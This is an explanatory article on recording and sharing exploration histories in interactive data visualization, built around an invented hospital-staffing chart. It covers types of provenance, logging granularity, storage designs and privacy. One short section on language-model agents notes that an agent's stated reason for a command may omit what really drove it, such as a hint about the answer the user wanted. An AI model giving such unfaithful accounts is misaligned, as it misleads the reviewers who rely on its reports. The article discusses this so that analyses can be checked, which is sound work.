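# Recording and sharing exploration histories for reproducible visual analysis

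## What an exploration history is and why it is recorded

An exploration history is an ordered record of the steps a person took while examining data on an interactive display, such as filtering, selecting, zooming and labelling, together with any notes they made. Analysts usually publish only a chart or a written finding, and most of the steps behind it are lost when the session ends. Visualization researchers have spent about two decades building tools that keep these steps so that analysts can retrace their own work and other people can follow or check it. Although many such tools exist, it is not fully settled how much another person can check using these records.

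### One chart and the session behind it

In an invented example, an analyst plots a table of 600 hospitals as a scatterplot, one dot per hospital, with patients per nurse along the bottom and the share of patients who return within a month up the side. Both figures are three-year averages. She filters out every hospital with fewer than 100 beds, which leaves 340 dots. A clump of 28 stands apart in the upper right, where staffing is thin and many patients come back, and she selects it by dragging a box around it. Next she switches to the latest year alone, and the clump spreads out until she can hardly see it. She decides that a single year is too noisy to trust, goes back to the averages, and colours the dots by type of owner. Of the 28 selected hospitals, 23 are private. She publishes that view as a single chart, with the clump circled and a caption about thin staffing in private hospitals.

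A reader of the chart sees 340 coloured dots and a circle, and can redraw it from the same table if the caption mentions the 100-bed filter. But the reader cannot recover the latest-year view, in which the clump nearly disappeared, or the analyst's reason for setting it aside. Nor can the reader tell whether she tried cut-offs of 50 and 200 beds before settling on 100, or how many other colourings she tried before finding a pattern. Some of this missing history affects how well the chart supports the claim. An analyst who tried one colouring and found 23 out of 28 has better evidence than an analyst who tried fifteen and published the best, though their charts may be identical.

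A user's steps cannot be reliably worked out from the final view. Koop (2023) points out in *When Provenance Aids and Complicates Reproducibility Judgments* that users can often reach the same view by reordering their steps or taking quite different ones.

### States, actions and the graph they form

*Graphical Histories for Visualization* (Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues, 2008) models a history as movement through a graph. Each node is a state, meaning all the settings and content that the software needs to redraw the display as it was at one moment. Each edge is an action that turns one state into the next. A state needs the content as well as the settings because the same filter applied to a revised table of hospital data, for example, gives a different picture.

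The hospital session has five states: all 600 dots, the 340 that survive the filter, the 340 with 28 selected, the latest-year view, and the coloured chart. The analyst visits the state with the selection twice, and two edges lead out of it. One goes to the latest-year view, which she did not develop further, and the other to the chart she published. A branching record like this is called a history graph. A plain undo list would have lost the latest-year view, since many programs delete the undone steps once the user goes back and does something new.

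*CommAID* (2021), a tool for analysing communication data, includes a history graph in which each node is an earlier filter state. Investigators can star important states, go back from a dead end, or start a new branch from any point. They can also combine chosen states into a printed report for the file. The designers had court cases in mind, where someone may have to explain a result long after the investigation ended.

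### Four kinds of provenance

The word "provenance" comes from the art trade, where it means the record of who has owned a painting. Xu, Ottley and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on the Analysis of User Interactions and Visualization Provenance*, trace how computer scientists borrowed it for data, computation, user interaction and reasoning. Analytic provenance is the record of how somebody reached an analytic result. Verma, Odak and Narechania (2026), in *SuperProvenanceWidgets*, define it narrowly as the documented history of how users engage with and manipulate visualizations, which is close to an exploration history. Broader definitions also include where the data came from, what the computer did to them, and why the analyst reached her conclusions.

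Koop divides this wider territory into four, and the hospital chart has something under each heading.

- **Data provenance** is the lineage of the data. Suppose the analyst built her table from a file of staffing returns and a file of discharge records. The lineage of any one dot then runs back to particular rows in both files.
- **Process provenance** covers the computing steps that produced the result. Here a script averaged the three years, dropped hospitals with no staffing figure and drew the dots.
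- **Interaction provenance** is the sequence of steps the user took with the display: the filter, the box around the clump, the switch to the latest year and back, the colouring.
- **Insight provenance** traces the reasons for a conclusion. The analyst's judgement that one year was too noisy belongs here.

The categories can overlap. Koop notes that filtering on a display also counts as a transformation of the data, so the 100-bed cut-off could fit under two headings.

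Software can log the first three kinds with little or no help from the user, but not insight. A log might show that the analyst looked at the latest-year view for eleven seconds and left, but it would be the same whether she judged the view noisy, disliked what she saw, or clicked the wrong button. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) similarly describes current tools as capturing mainly observable behaviour and giving limited support for recording the reasoning behind it.

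*Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis* (Ragan, Endert and colleagues, 2015) classifies provenance slightly differently, into five types. It includes process under data and makes the history of views a separate type. A more useful change for anyone who wants to check a conclusion is that it splits Koop's insight into two types. Insight is a finding, such as "most of these hospitals are private", and rationale is the reasoning behind a finding or a step. An analyst can write down findings as they occur because they are fairly infrequent, but reasoning is continuous, and Ragan and colleagues think a complete record of it may be impossible.

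### Reproducing and replicating

Koop takes his definition of reproducibility from the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines it as obtaining consistent computational results using "the same input data, computational steps, methods, code ...". The National Academies define replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

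A reader reproduces the hospital chart by running the same script on the same table, setting the filter to 100 beds and getting the same 340 dots. Replicating the finding means gathering figures for other hospitals, or for later years, and again finding that thinly staffed private hospitals have more patients return. If a second analyst works from the original table without seeing the first analyst's steps, the exercise fits neither definition exactly. It belongs with replication, because agreement between the two analysts is evidence about the finding as well as the software. Usage in the field varies, and Ragan and colleagues list "replication" among the purposes of provenance but mean what the National Academies call reproducing.

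Even reproducing a chart is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. In one of Koop's examples, a reader runs the published code with the same version of the plotting library but gets a chart with a different font, colours and axis limits, because the reader had set different defaults and the provenance did not include the original ones. In a second example, one data point is missing. Few people would notice 339 dots instead of 340, but a record of the data source should reveal the change at once. Two people can also draw different conclusions from identical charts, and comparing pixels or tables will not reveal that difference.

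The definition also omits steps that did not help produce the published chart, such as the latest-year view. The chart can therefore be reproducible even if the most awkward thing the analyst saw is lost. Koop observes that people judging reproducibility generally ignore such exploration, and suggests that perhaps they should consider it.

### What people want the record for

The most obvious reason to keep a history is that memory is poor. Verma and colleagues point out that people can remember only so many past interactions and that these memories fade. Ragan and colleagues sorted the purposes they found in the literature into six categories, which differ in how much of the history they require.

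| Purpose | In the hospital case | How much of the record it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing | The analyst steps back from the latest-year view | The previous state, or the last action and a way to reverse it |
| Recalling | After two weeks away, she wants to know which cut-offs she has tried | The whole history, dead ends included |
| Reproducing | A reader redraws the published chart | One complete state, with the data and the code |
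| Collaborating | A colleague takes over the unfinished analysis | The whole history, with names attached |
| Presenting | She explains the result to hospital managers | One state, or a few chosen ones |
| Studying users | A researcher asks how analysts settle on a cut-off | Whole histories, from many sessions |

Some of these rows cover tasks that need different amounts of history. Undoing several steps requires several recorded states, and returning to an abandoned branch requires a record of the branches. Someone who only wants a colleague's opinion on one view can send that one state. Handing over a whole investigation requires more, and the scientists in *Exploring Collaborative Immersive Visualization & Analytics for High-Dimensional Scientific Data* (2026) repeatedly asked for "snapshots", "recordings" and a way to see "who did what when". Ragan and colleagues distinguish collaboration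 from presentation by audience. Collaborators are doing the same analysis, whereas a presentation is for people outside it, such as managers or the public, who mostly want a coherent account of how the analyst reached the findings.

Reproduction requires only part of the history. Redrawing the chart requires one state, while repeating the analysis also requires the filter, selection and colouring steps that led to it. A history trimmed to those steps would omit the latest-year view, which is the step a sceptical reader would most want to see.

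An audit does need that step. Verma and colleagues built a software library that records every use of every slider, dropdown and checkbox in an interface and draws the sequence as a timeline. They imagine a data science team that exports the record of a colleague's session and checks it for anomalies, and an analyst who notices from the display that she has never touched certain filters. With such a record, a reviewer of the hospital chart would see that the analyst switched to the latest year once and came back, and that she never filtered by region. The reviewer would then have a better idea of what to ask about than with the chart alone. However, Verma and colleagues assessed the library themselves against a list of design criteria and ran no trial with reviewers, so the paper gives no evidence on how often a reviewer would catch a real problem this way.

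### Where the practice came from

The idea of an exploration history goes back to the undo command. Brown University's File Retrieval and Editing System, begun in 1968, may have had the first one, which could reverse only a single step. Bill Joy's C shell of 1978 gave Unix users a list of past commands that they could edit and run again, and programs that could undo a whole series of edits spread in the 1980s. In 2008, Heer and colleagues surveyed the designs of history tools, including those in graphics editors, web browsers and simulation software, and then built a branching history into Tableau, a commercial program for charting databases.

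Scientists who run long computations approached the problem differently, through scientific workflow systems. These let a researcher link processing steps into a chain (read the file, average the years, draw the plot) and keep track of it. *Vis-a-Vis* (2020) names Kepler and Triana among the tools that follow the history of workflows and data. VisTrails, from the mid-2000s, did this specifically for visualization. It recorded how the chain of steps changed over time, so that a scientist could reproduce an earlier picture or branch off from it. Ragan and colleagues count it among the earliest visualization tools with that focus.

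Research on provenance in visual analytics, the field that combines interactive displays with automated analysis, grew out of both strands. The 2020 survey by Xu and colleagues is the best overview of it. They searched four journals and five conferences from 2009 to 2019, collected 266 candidate papers and kept 105. The yearly count in the final set rose unevenly from 9 in 2009 to 19 in 2019, with only 2 in 2011. They sort the papers by why the researchers analysed provenance, what form they encoded it in, and how they analysed it. The "why" category has six goals: understanding the user, evaluating systems and algorithms, building software that adapts to its user, steering statistical models, replicating or verifying an analysis, and generating reports.

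Xu and colleagues left out work on collaboration that only records and shares a history without analysing it further, so their survey has a large gap for readers interested in shared records. They acknowledge that their view of the field is narrow. Checking results is a minor theme in the papers they included. They count 214 pairings of a goal with a method of analysis (a paper can count more than once), of which 67 concern understanding the user and 18 concern replication. They also note that few of the papers make their own code, methods or data available, which is a shortcoming in a field that offers tools for reproducible science.

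In more recent work, *VisCanvas* (2026) applies the idea to charts that people make with the help of a language model, and treats each earlier chart as a possible starting point for the next question.

Researchers who study the inside of language models now publish attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which internal components influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. They prune, group and label these graphs by hand before publishing them. Like a reader of the hospital chart, a reader of the finished graph sees the result but not the discarded groupings or changes of mind behind it, unless somebody recorded them.

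## Deciding what to record

Designers of a recording tool have to decide how large a step counts as one entry in the history. A minute of work can fill several hundred entries if the software logs every mouse movement, or one entry if it logs only that the user applied a filter. Unlogged details can't be recovered later, which is a reason to log everything, but people also have to be able to read the log. Ragan and colleagues describe a system, Glass Box, that logged every low-level event on an analyst's computer. It captured the events successfully, but making sense of the logs remained an open problem.

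### From mouse events to tasks

Gotz and Zhou (2009), in *Characterizing users' visual analytic activity for insight provenance*, describe analytic activity at four levels of detail, a scheme several later researchers have borrowed. They watched 30 people work for an hour each, some looking for stocks to invest in and others planning a business event in several cities. The two groups used different software, but both broke their task into smaller aims and pursued them through similar steps, such as zooming in and making a note.

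The lowest level is the event, a single click, drag or key press that means little by itself. Next comes the action, the smallest step that has a recognisable purpose, such as filtering or sorting. A sub-task is a concrete aim that takes several actions, and a task is the open-ended goal behind the whole session. In the hospital example from the previous section, the analyst dragged a box around a clump of 28 dots. With invented figures, that one gesture looks like this at each level:

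| Level | The entry in the history | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Mouse pressed at 612, 140; 37 movements; released at 790, 255 | Which hospitals lay inside the box |
| Action | Select the 28 hospitals with more than 9 patients per nurse and more than 18% returning | Why she wanted those hospitals |
| Sub-task | Find out what the hospitals in the clump have in common | The steps she took to find out |
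| Task | Explain why patients return within a month | Nearly everything she did |

Translating between the two lower levels is harder than it looks in the table. In one of Gotz and Zhou's examples, sorting a list of companies takes about nine events: a drag, a right click, a menu choice, several key presses and a last click. In another, a user of Google Maps can zoom in with a double click, a slider or a plus button, so the same action can leave three different traces. Software that has only the events must guess which action they represent. Gotz and Zhou avoided this guesswork in their prototype, HARVEST, by having each chart report the action directly. One developer had built a chart with many different menus and gestures, and found that they corresponded to four actions.

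The catalogue of actions has 20 types by the paper's count, though its table lists 21. Each action has parameters, such as the cut-off of a filter, and an "intent". The intent is less informative than its name suggests, because it takes one of only four values, according to whether the user meant to change the data, the picture, the notes or the history itself. Gadhave, Görtler and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intent Behind Selections in Scatterplot Visualizations*, object that HARVEST captured that an action took place but not why.

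HARVEST uses the user's notes and bookmarks to group actions into sub-tasks. Gotz and Zhou had noticed that people explore for a while and then write something down or save a view, so the software treats a run of exploring steps that ends in a note or a bookmark as one unit, called a trail. A trail can include returns to earlier steps, and it can build on earlier trails. In one example, a user bookmarked a chart in which Northern Rock, a British bank that was about to fail, appeared in more news articles about England than any other bank. The bookmark didn't show how the user had found this, but the trail showed that the user had started from a jump in the number of articles about England in September 2007 and then narrowed the search to those articles.

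The method works less well for lines of inquiry that produce no findings. The hospital analyst looked at the latest-year view but wrote nothing down, so no note marks that episode as a separate sub-task. The evidence for HARVEST is also limited. Gotz and Zhou interviewed a few developers and users, who liked it, but acknowledge that it still needed fuller studies.

### Matching the record to its purpose

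Ragan and colleagues instead start by asking what the record is for. Their framework combines the five types of provenance described earlier (data, visualization, interaction, insight and rationale) with the six purposes, from undoing a step to studying users. They built it by coding 50 papers, then rated how strongly a sample of projects emphasised each type and purpose. Projects commonly emphasised recall, but few concentrated on presentation or on studying how people analyse data. Work that recorded rationale for either of these two purposes was especially scarce.

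The framework is most useful for seeing why one log rarely serves two purposes well. Suppose the hospital charting program needs an undo button, and its makers also want to know where users get stuck. Undo and a usability study need different log entries under almost every type.

| Type | Needed for undo | Needed for a usability study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The table as it was before the step | Which table was open, and any loading errors |
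| Visualization | The previous state in full | What was on the screen when the user hesitated |
| Interaction | One entry for each filter, selection or colouring | Hovers, pauses, wrong clicks and undos, with times |
| Insight | Nothing | When the user found something, and what it was |
| Rationale | Nothing | What the user was trying to do at the time |

The makers could not learn from an undo log that the analyst spent twenty seconds looking for the menu that changes the year, because she changed nothing while she looked. Many programs also delete undone steps, which are some of the best evidence of a confusing design. The study's log would make a poor undo list, though. If every mouse movement were an entry, the analyst would have to press undo 39 times to remove one box. Gotz and Zhou used undo as a test when they drew up their catalogue. A user may want to undo a filter or a zoom but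 never a single click, so they tried to define every action at the level of a filter or a zoom.

Ragan and colleagues recommend that anyone describing a tool state what it records directly, what people can infer from the record, and what it may not capture. If the shared hospital history contains no filter by region, a reviewer who does not know what the program logs cannot tell whether the analyst never tried one or the program did not log it.

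### Steps too slight to undo

Hovering is the standard difficult case. When the analyst rests the pointer on a dot, the program shows the hospital's name until she moves away. She wouldn't expect an undo button to bring the name back. But if she read the names of six hospitals before drawing her box, a reviewer might want to know that she knew which hospitals she was selecting.

In *Trrack*, Cutler, Gadhave and Lex describe a software library that lets one record serve both needs. Trrack adds a history graph to web-based charts, and a developer can label any kind of action as ephemeral. The graph stores ephemeral actions and their times like any others, but undo and redo skip them. The library's history view also collapses them into groups by default, so a reader sees the filters and selections first and can expand the hovers if they matter.

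The label applies to a kind of action, so it covers hovers that can mean very different things. In *Results and Challenges in Visualizing Analytic Provenance of Text Analysis Tasks*, Linder, Peña and colleagues logged six people as they read documents about illegal arms dealing and tried to work out who was connected to whom. One participant's session produced 637 logged events, and in 527 of them the pointer had only entered a document's window. Some of these were accidents, since a pointer crosses several windows on its way to somewhere else. Others occurred as the participant moved back and forth between documents to compare them, but their log entries look the same as the accidental ones.

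The same study shows that a log may contain little when the analyst is working hardest. One participant stopped for about six minutes to read and plan, and the five-minute segment that fell in this period contained a single search. Recording the mouse in finer detail would not have helped, because the participant didn't move it or click on anything.

### Getting at the reasons

Software has to ask the analyst for her reasons or guess them. The oldest method is to have her type notes. Gotz and Zhou consider it impractical to write down a reason for every step, because the steps come too fast. In practice, people save the final picture with a short description and leave out views that seemed unimportant, including some that directly prompted their next question. In Gotz and Zhou's example, a financial analyst keeps only the charts that support the final recommendation. Notes are therefore likely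 to favor views that support the conclusion and to omit ones like the latest-year view of the hospitals.

Analysts can think aloud while a recorder runs. In *A Survey on Interaction Log Analysis for Evaluating Exploratory Visualizations*, ElTayeby and Dou judge this much less intrusive than note-taking, which takes attention away from the analysis. But the researcher then has to go through the recording and match remarks to actions by hand, which ElTayeby and Dou call impractical for large numbers of participants. Some researchers think that any reporting disturbs the work, so they record the screen without sound instead, but this loses most of the information about the analyst's reasons.

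The error rate of notes or speech is hard to measure because there is usually nothing more direct to compare them with. Sometimes the log partly supports them. One of Linder and colleagues' participants remarked, "I feel like I'm doing a depth first search", and the software's summary of that participant's log showed the same topics continuing from one segment to the next. However, this is one remark from one session, and it concerns overall strategy, not the reason for any particular step.

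Analysts have limited patience for writing notes, and Ragan and colleagues offer sensible advice on when to ask for them. In their experience, which they present as anecdotal, readers can most easily infer the reasoning from a log when the steps follow a normal sequence, and notes matter most where the analyst departs from it. A program could follow this advice by asking for a sentence only when the analyst abandons a branch or reverses a choice. The hospital analyst would then have had to answer one question, about the step a reviewer most needs explained.

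A tag takes even less effort. In Trrack, each node of the history can store a written note, a label for the type of step and any other data the developer chooses, so an interface could let the analyst pick a reason from a short list. Gadhave and colleagues built a prototype that suggests tags. It runs standard algorithms on the data to find sets of points that form patterns, such as clusters, outliers and trends. When the analyst selects some points, the prototype ranks the patterns by how well they match her selection. If she clicks on "cluster", the history stores that word along with the algorithm and its settings, and the full cluster replaces the points she selected by hand.

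To test the predictions, Gadhave and colleagues recruited 128 people online and told them which pattern to select in artificial scatterplots of 200 to 222 points. They report that the system identified the correct kind of pattern 70% of the time, or 77% if nearly equivalent patterns also counted. This is a good result for such a simple input, but the study tested only whether the software could recover an instruction, which is narrower than inferring intent. A real analyst may select points for a reason unrelated to any pattern in the data, for instance because she used to work at those hospitals.

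The researchers also dropped every trial in which predictions were available but the participant did not use them. Participants used them in only 61% of trials, and in 53% of trials in a later study. Gadhave and colleagues suspect that the others were saving effort, but say they have no definite answer. Some participants may have found the suggestions wrong, in which case dropping those trials makes the system look better than it is.

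Suggestions can also alter the selection they are supposed to explain. Gadhave and colleagues scored each selection by its overlap with points that five doctoral students had marked, using the Jaccard index: the number of points in both sets divided by the number in either. A participant who selects 28 points, including 27 of the 31 correct ones, scores 27/32, or about 0.84. For clusters, the median score was 0.92 with suggestions and 0.88 without. For outliers, it was 0.72 with suggestions and 0.81 without, because the algorithm was poor at finding outliers and people accepted what it offered. When the researchers added a better algorithm and repeated the outlier task with 130 people, the score was higher with suggestions (0.735) than without (0.67). However, most of this reversal came from the lower unaided score in the second study, as the aided score had barely changed.

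The first outlier result is a reason to be wary of relying on such tags. A history from one of those sessions would record that the user selected outliers with an algorithm's support, but the selection would be worse than the one the user would have made alone. To judge that record, a later reader needs to know which points the user picked before accepting the suggestion.

Other researchers try to infer the larger aim of a session from the log alone. Gramazio, Huang and Laidlaw (2017), in *An Analysis of Automated Visual Analysis Classification*, studied MAGI, a website where cancer researchers explore genetic mutations. They replayed logs of mouse activity to five pairs of experts, one in genomics and one in visualization, and asked each pair to choose a label for what the user had been doing. The eight labels included looking up a particular gene, browsing without direction, and "junk"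 for sessions with no discernible analysis.

Each pair matched the most common label on between 65% and 77% of the 48 logs that every pair saw. These figures are somewhat high because a pair's own answer counted towards the most common label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.405. At least four of the five pairs agreed on 20 of the 48 logs. Gramazio and colleagues then trained standard classifiers on the experts' labels and reached up to 73% accuracy, and up to 91% when separating junk from the rest.

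Those scores measure agreement with the experts. The people who had used the website never said what they were trying to do, so five pairs could agree on a label and all be wrong. The labels are also broad. A reviewer would learn from even a correct label only that the hospital analyst was comparing groups, not why she preferred the three-year averages.

### When a language model runs the analysis

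A language-model agent explores data by issuing tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, such as "keep hospitals with at least 100 beds". The software that runs the agent can routinely store each call with its result. The resulting log is at the level of Gotz and Zhou's actions, with the parameters included and no mouse movements to interpret. Many agents also write a sentence or two before each call about what they are doing and why, and these notes seem to provide what human histories lack.

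Readers should treat a model's explanation of a command as the model's own account, which may be incomplete or wrong. The same model writes both the explanation and the command, and logging both does not show that the first led to the second. A plausible explanation can leave out what actually determined the choice, such as a hint in the request about which answer the user wanted.

An agent allows a test that would be hard to run on a person, because an analyst who has already seen the data cannot forget it. Suppose the agent switches from the latest year back to the averages and explains that a single year is too noisy. Someone can restart it from the same state with figures for the latest year that are plainly not noisy. If it still switches back in run after run, the noise was probably not the deciding reason.

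Because agents make analyses easy to repeat, whole runs can now also be missing from the record. A person could run the agent twenty times on the hospital table and share only the complete log of the run with the most striking result. Every step in that log would be genuine, but a reader could not tell from it that the other nineteen runs existed. Anyone who wants such a log to count as evidence would need to record all the runs as well as the steps within them.

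### What a detailed log reveals about the analyst

A log detailed enough to show how somebody works may also reveal their personality. *Finding Waldo*, a 2014 study by Brown and colleagues, recorded people as they searched a picture for a hidden figure. *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis* (2018) reports that off-the-shelf algorithms could use low-level clicks and mouse movements from the study to predict how long people took and some of their personality traits. According to ElTayeby and Dou, the traits included extraversion, neuroticism and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them). Gramazio and colleagues report 83% accuracy in telling slow searchers from fast ones. An employer might be tempted to use such predictions even where they are unreliable.

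Researchers who build these models often want to help the user. ElTayeby and Dou describe hopes for interfaces that adapt to a person's abilities, and other researchers have used interaction logs to detect biased analysis as it happens. But an analyst who agrees to share a history so that others can check a chart has not necessarily agreed to have her character assessed.

Removing names and search terms is the most familiar remedy. The MAGI logs were anonymised and recorded only the number of genes and datasets each user had searched for, the page layout and the mouse activity. Observers could still agree fairly often on what kind of analysis was under way. Anonymising a log therefore hides less than it seems to. In a small field, a colleague might be able to guess who the user was from the type of analysis and the time of day.

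Another option is to record less. Cutler and colleagues designed Trrack so that developers choose which actions to track, and by default the library keeps the history only in the computer's memory. A program that logs actions but not the underlying mouse movements leaves out much of the data used in the personality predictions. A reviewer of the hospital chart would lose little, because the filters, the selection and the visit to the latest-year view are all actions. But the history would still expose the analyst's mistakes and false starts, which are part of what a reviewer hopes to see.

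## How a history is stored

For each recorded step, designers can have the software save the whole state, only the action that led to it, or a mixture of the two. This choice determines how much space a history takes and how long a user waits to return to an earlier moment. It also affects how easily readers can check the analysis, because some histories are of little use without the program that made them.

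### Four ways to write down a step

The simplest design saves a full state after every step. When the hospital analyst sets her filter to 100 beds, the software saves the new cut-off along with the year, the axes, the colours and every other setting, even though those haven't changed. To return to that moment, it loads the copy. *TimeTraveller*, the undo component of the genome browser JBrowse, stores snapshots this way. Heer and colleagues note that deleting one saved state doesn't harm the others. The main weakness is storage size, since most of each copy repeats the one before. A state alone also doesn't describe what the user did, so a reader has to compare two copies to work that out.

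Alternatively, the software can save only the action and its parameters, for example "set the minimum number of beds to 100". It recovers an earlier moment by rerunning the actions from the start, or by undoing them one at a time from the present. Undoing requires an inverse for every action. To undo this one, the software must also have saved the previous minimum. Action records are tiny, but jumps between distant moments are slow. If a later version of the program carries out the filter differently, every state after the filter may change. Someone who deletes an early action has to rerun the later ones, and some of them may depend on the deleted one.

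Hybrid designs save every action and, at intervals, a full state, called a checkpoint. To reach an earlier moment, the software loads the last checkpoint before it and runs only the actions in between, which shortens the wait. But a reader still needs the original program to run those actions, and the developer has to maintain two kinds of record and decide how far apart to put the checkpoints.

Trrack, the library for web-based charts from the previous section, saves only the settings that differ from the last full state at most steps. To restore a step, it loads that full state and overwrites those settings, without running any of the program's actions. The differences tend to grow as the user changes more settings and could become as large as the state itself, so Trrack saves a new full state when the number of changed settings passes a threshold.

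The choice between logging actions and logging states depends largely on the size of a program's state. Heer and colleagues found that graphics editors usually log actions, because a drawing can be very large, while browser histories log states, because a web address is short. Visualization tools have used both methods.

### A worked comparison

As an illustration, suppose a session has 1,000 steps and each state has 100 settings of 0.5 kB each, or 50 kB in total, with the data table stored separately. An action record takes up 0.2 kB, and running an action takes 0.05 seconds. The hybrid design saves a checkpoint every 40 steps. The difference design saves a new full state once 40 settings have changed since the last one. In the worst case, every step changes a setting that the user has not touched since the last full state. All four designs also save the starting state.

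| Design | Total storage | Work needed to reach step 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Full state at every step | 1,001 states, about 50 MB | Load one state |
| Actions only | 50 kB plus 1,000 actions, 250 kB | Run 900 actions from the start, 45 seconds |
| Actions with checkpoints | 26 states plus 1,000 actions, 1.5 MB | Load step 880 and run 20 actions, 1 second |
| Differences from the last full state | 26 states plus 975 differences, about 11 MB | Load step 880 and overwrite 20 settings |

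Under the actions-only design, a user already at step 1,000 could reach step 900 faster by undoing 100 actions, which takes about 5 seconds if every action has an inverse.

The 11 MB figure is pessimistic, because people tend to adjust the same few settings repeatedly. If all 1,000 steps involved the same five settings, no difference would exceed 2.5 kB and the software would never need a second full state, so the total would be about 2.5 MB. On these assumptions, saving differences still takes more space than saving actions with checkpoints, but it lets people recover a state without running the program's actions.

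Published descriptions of Trrack differ on what it compares each state with. In the paper by Cutler and colleagues, it is the last full state, as in the table. In *Introducing Trrack*, a blog post from the Visualization Design Lab, which made the library, it is the previous step. If the blog post is right, the worst case above would shrink to about 1.8 MB, but reaching step 900 would require applying 20 differences in order. Overwriting settings is quick, so a user would probably not notice the delay.

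Fifty megabytes is not much for a laptop either, but storage becomes a nuisance when many sessions go to a server. A study with 128 participants, each producing a history of that size, would collect 6.4 GB. Cutler and colleagues publish no measurements of size or speed for Trrack, and they do not say how often it should write a full state.

### How a history graph keeps an abandoned path

Most programs keep earlier states in two stacks, one for undo and one for redo. Pressing undo puts the current state on the redo stack. When the user does something new, the program empties the redo stack, because the states in it no longer follow from the current one.

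The hospital session, for example, has five states: A (all the dots), B (the filtered dots), C (the selection), D (the latest-year view) and E (the published chart). The history runs from A through B to C, then forks to D and E.

| What the analyst does | Undo stack | Current state | Redo stack | Edges in the history graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the latest year | A, B, C | D | Empty | A–B, B–C, C–D |
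| Presses undo | A, B | C | D | A–B, B–C, C–D |
| Colours by owner | A, B, C | E | Empty | A–B, B–C, C–D, C–E |

When she colours the dots, the stacks lose D for good. In the graph, undo only moves the current-node marker from D back to C, and colouring the dots gives C a second branch. Cutler and colleagues point out that Redux, a popular library for managing the state of web applications, supports basic undo but loses the abandoned path, as the stacks do.

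Any of the four storage designs can support branches. For example, software that stores only actions reaches E by running the actions along the path from A through B and C, and skips the action that led to D.

A graph of states may still omit some of what happened. If the analyst went back to D three more times just to look at it, the graph would gain no new nodes, because looking doesn't change the state. The times stored with the nodes would show that D came before E, but a reviewer would need a separate log of visits to see how often she returned to D.

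### VisTrails and changes to a workflow

The workflow system VisTrails stores the user's changes to the chain of processing steps instead of a set of states. *Towards Provenance-Enabling ParaView* calls this change-based provenance. The software shows the changes as a version tree, also called a vistrail. Each node represents a version of the workflow, which the software can rebuild by applying all the changes on the path from the root to that node.

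If the hospital analyst worked this way, her workflow might read the table, average three years, drop hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and draw the dots. Changing the cut-off to 50 would add one small record and create a new version. Going back and trying 200 would start another branch. The two versions share every step before the cut-off changed, so a reader could see where they diverge. According to *Visualization of Network Data Provenance*, VisTrails users can move between versions, compare workflows and their results visually, and examine the actions that led to a result. Heer and colleagues report that users can also search by example for related sessions, including other people's, which few history tools of the time allowed.

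This would show which other cut-offs the analyst tried, one of the questions the published hospital chart left open. However, the tree records changes to the workflow, so a selection of 28 dots appears only if the user or the software turns it into a processing step. In a doctoral thesis, Gadhave (2024), one of Trrack's makers, argues that building workflows explicitly makes them easy to reuse but sacrifices the speed and spontaneity of working directly on a chart. An analyst who follows a hunch by clicking on dots may not want to stop and add a step to a diagram.

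*Towards Provenance-Enabling ParaView* extends the change-based model to other applications, including ParaView, a program for visualizing scientific data. The software records changes as the user makes them through the ordinary interface, so the user gets a version tree without having to build a workflow.

### Making a long history readable

A history of 1,000 nodes is hard to read even if the software can load any node instantly. Heer and colleagues addressed this when they redesigned the history in Tableau. Tableau users make charts by dragging database fields onto "shelves" for position, colour, size and so on. The program turns their contents into a statement in a language called VizQL, which specifies what data to fetch and how to draw them. One short statement therefore describes a whole state, apart from the data.

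Tableau already kept these statements on undo and redo stacks. Heer and colleagues replaced the stacks with a branching history and stored with each entry the action that produced it, including the action's parameters. The software could then caption an entry with what the user had done. They too call the result a hybrid, but unlike the checkpoint design, it stores a full state in every entry and uses the action mainly as a description.

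The history appears along the bottom of the screen as a strip of small pictures with captions. Clicking on a picture returns the user to that state. A tree diagram would take up too much room, so the strip lists the branches one after another. The pictures are 120 pixels square. In an earlier study of web browsing, people recognised sites they had visited from pictures of that size with 80% accuracy. People may do worse with charts, because two scatterplots of the same hospitals usually look more alike than two websites do. Users can also narrow the strip to charts of a certain type, charts that include a certain data field, or views they have bookmarked.

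To shorten the strip, the software merges related steps into one picture. It merges runs of formatting changes, filters and sorts less than 30 seconds apart, and shelf changes less than 5 seconds apart. A bookmark, written note or long pause prevents merging. Heer and colleagues estimated the savings from the logs of 36 users, 9 of whom worked for Tableau. The merging rules removed 9,799 of the 17,401 steps that would have appeared in the strip, or about 56%. These users didn't have the strip, so their logs can't show whether merging would have made their histories easier to follow.

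Merging can hide the steps a reviewer is looking for. If the hospital analyst tried cut-offs of 50, 200 and 100 beds within a minute, the strip would probably show only the last one. The record would still contain all three steps, and undo would go back through them one at a time.

The developers of Grida, a graphics editor, reject merging steps after the program has recorded them, because merging would change the undo history and erase steps that a user performed separately. The editor instead waits until a burst of small edits is over and records it as one step. This makes undo predictable, but the individual edits never enter the history. Tableau's arrangement is better for someone checking an analysis, because it shortens the display and leaves the record intact.

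Heer and colleagues designed their software to remove a state from the strip when the user undoes it, and to delete it from the underlying history if the user then does something new. They reasoned that most undone steps are mistakes, and their logs contained 1,023 undos but only 82 redos. Branches survive only if the user goes back by clicking on a picture, or has bookmarked or annotated a state on the abandoned path. Under this rule, the hospital analyst would have erased the latest-year view by using the undo button to go back.

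In return, the rule removed only 941 steps, or 5.4% of the total, and the merging rules account for all the other savings. The ratio of undos to redos is also weak evidence that undone steps don't matter. It shows that users seldom went straight back to a state they had undone, but a reviewer may care about that state even if the analyst doesn't. Hiding undone states in the strip but keeping them in the record would have given users nearly all the benefit.

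Trrack's companion library, TrrackVis, keeps the whole history and lets the reader open or close parts of it. It draws the graph as a tree, and a developer can group a run of steps, such as all those that led to a particular finding, so that they collapse into one node. *CommAID* gives the current node and the ends of branches special colours to help readers find their way and easily spot abandoned lines of inquiry.

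### What a developer must supply

To use Trrack, a developer first lists the settings that make up the application's state. For the hospital chart, these might be the bed cut-off, the selected hospitals, the year and the colouring. The developer then attaches observers to these settings. An observer is a function that updates the relevant part of the display when its setting changes.

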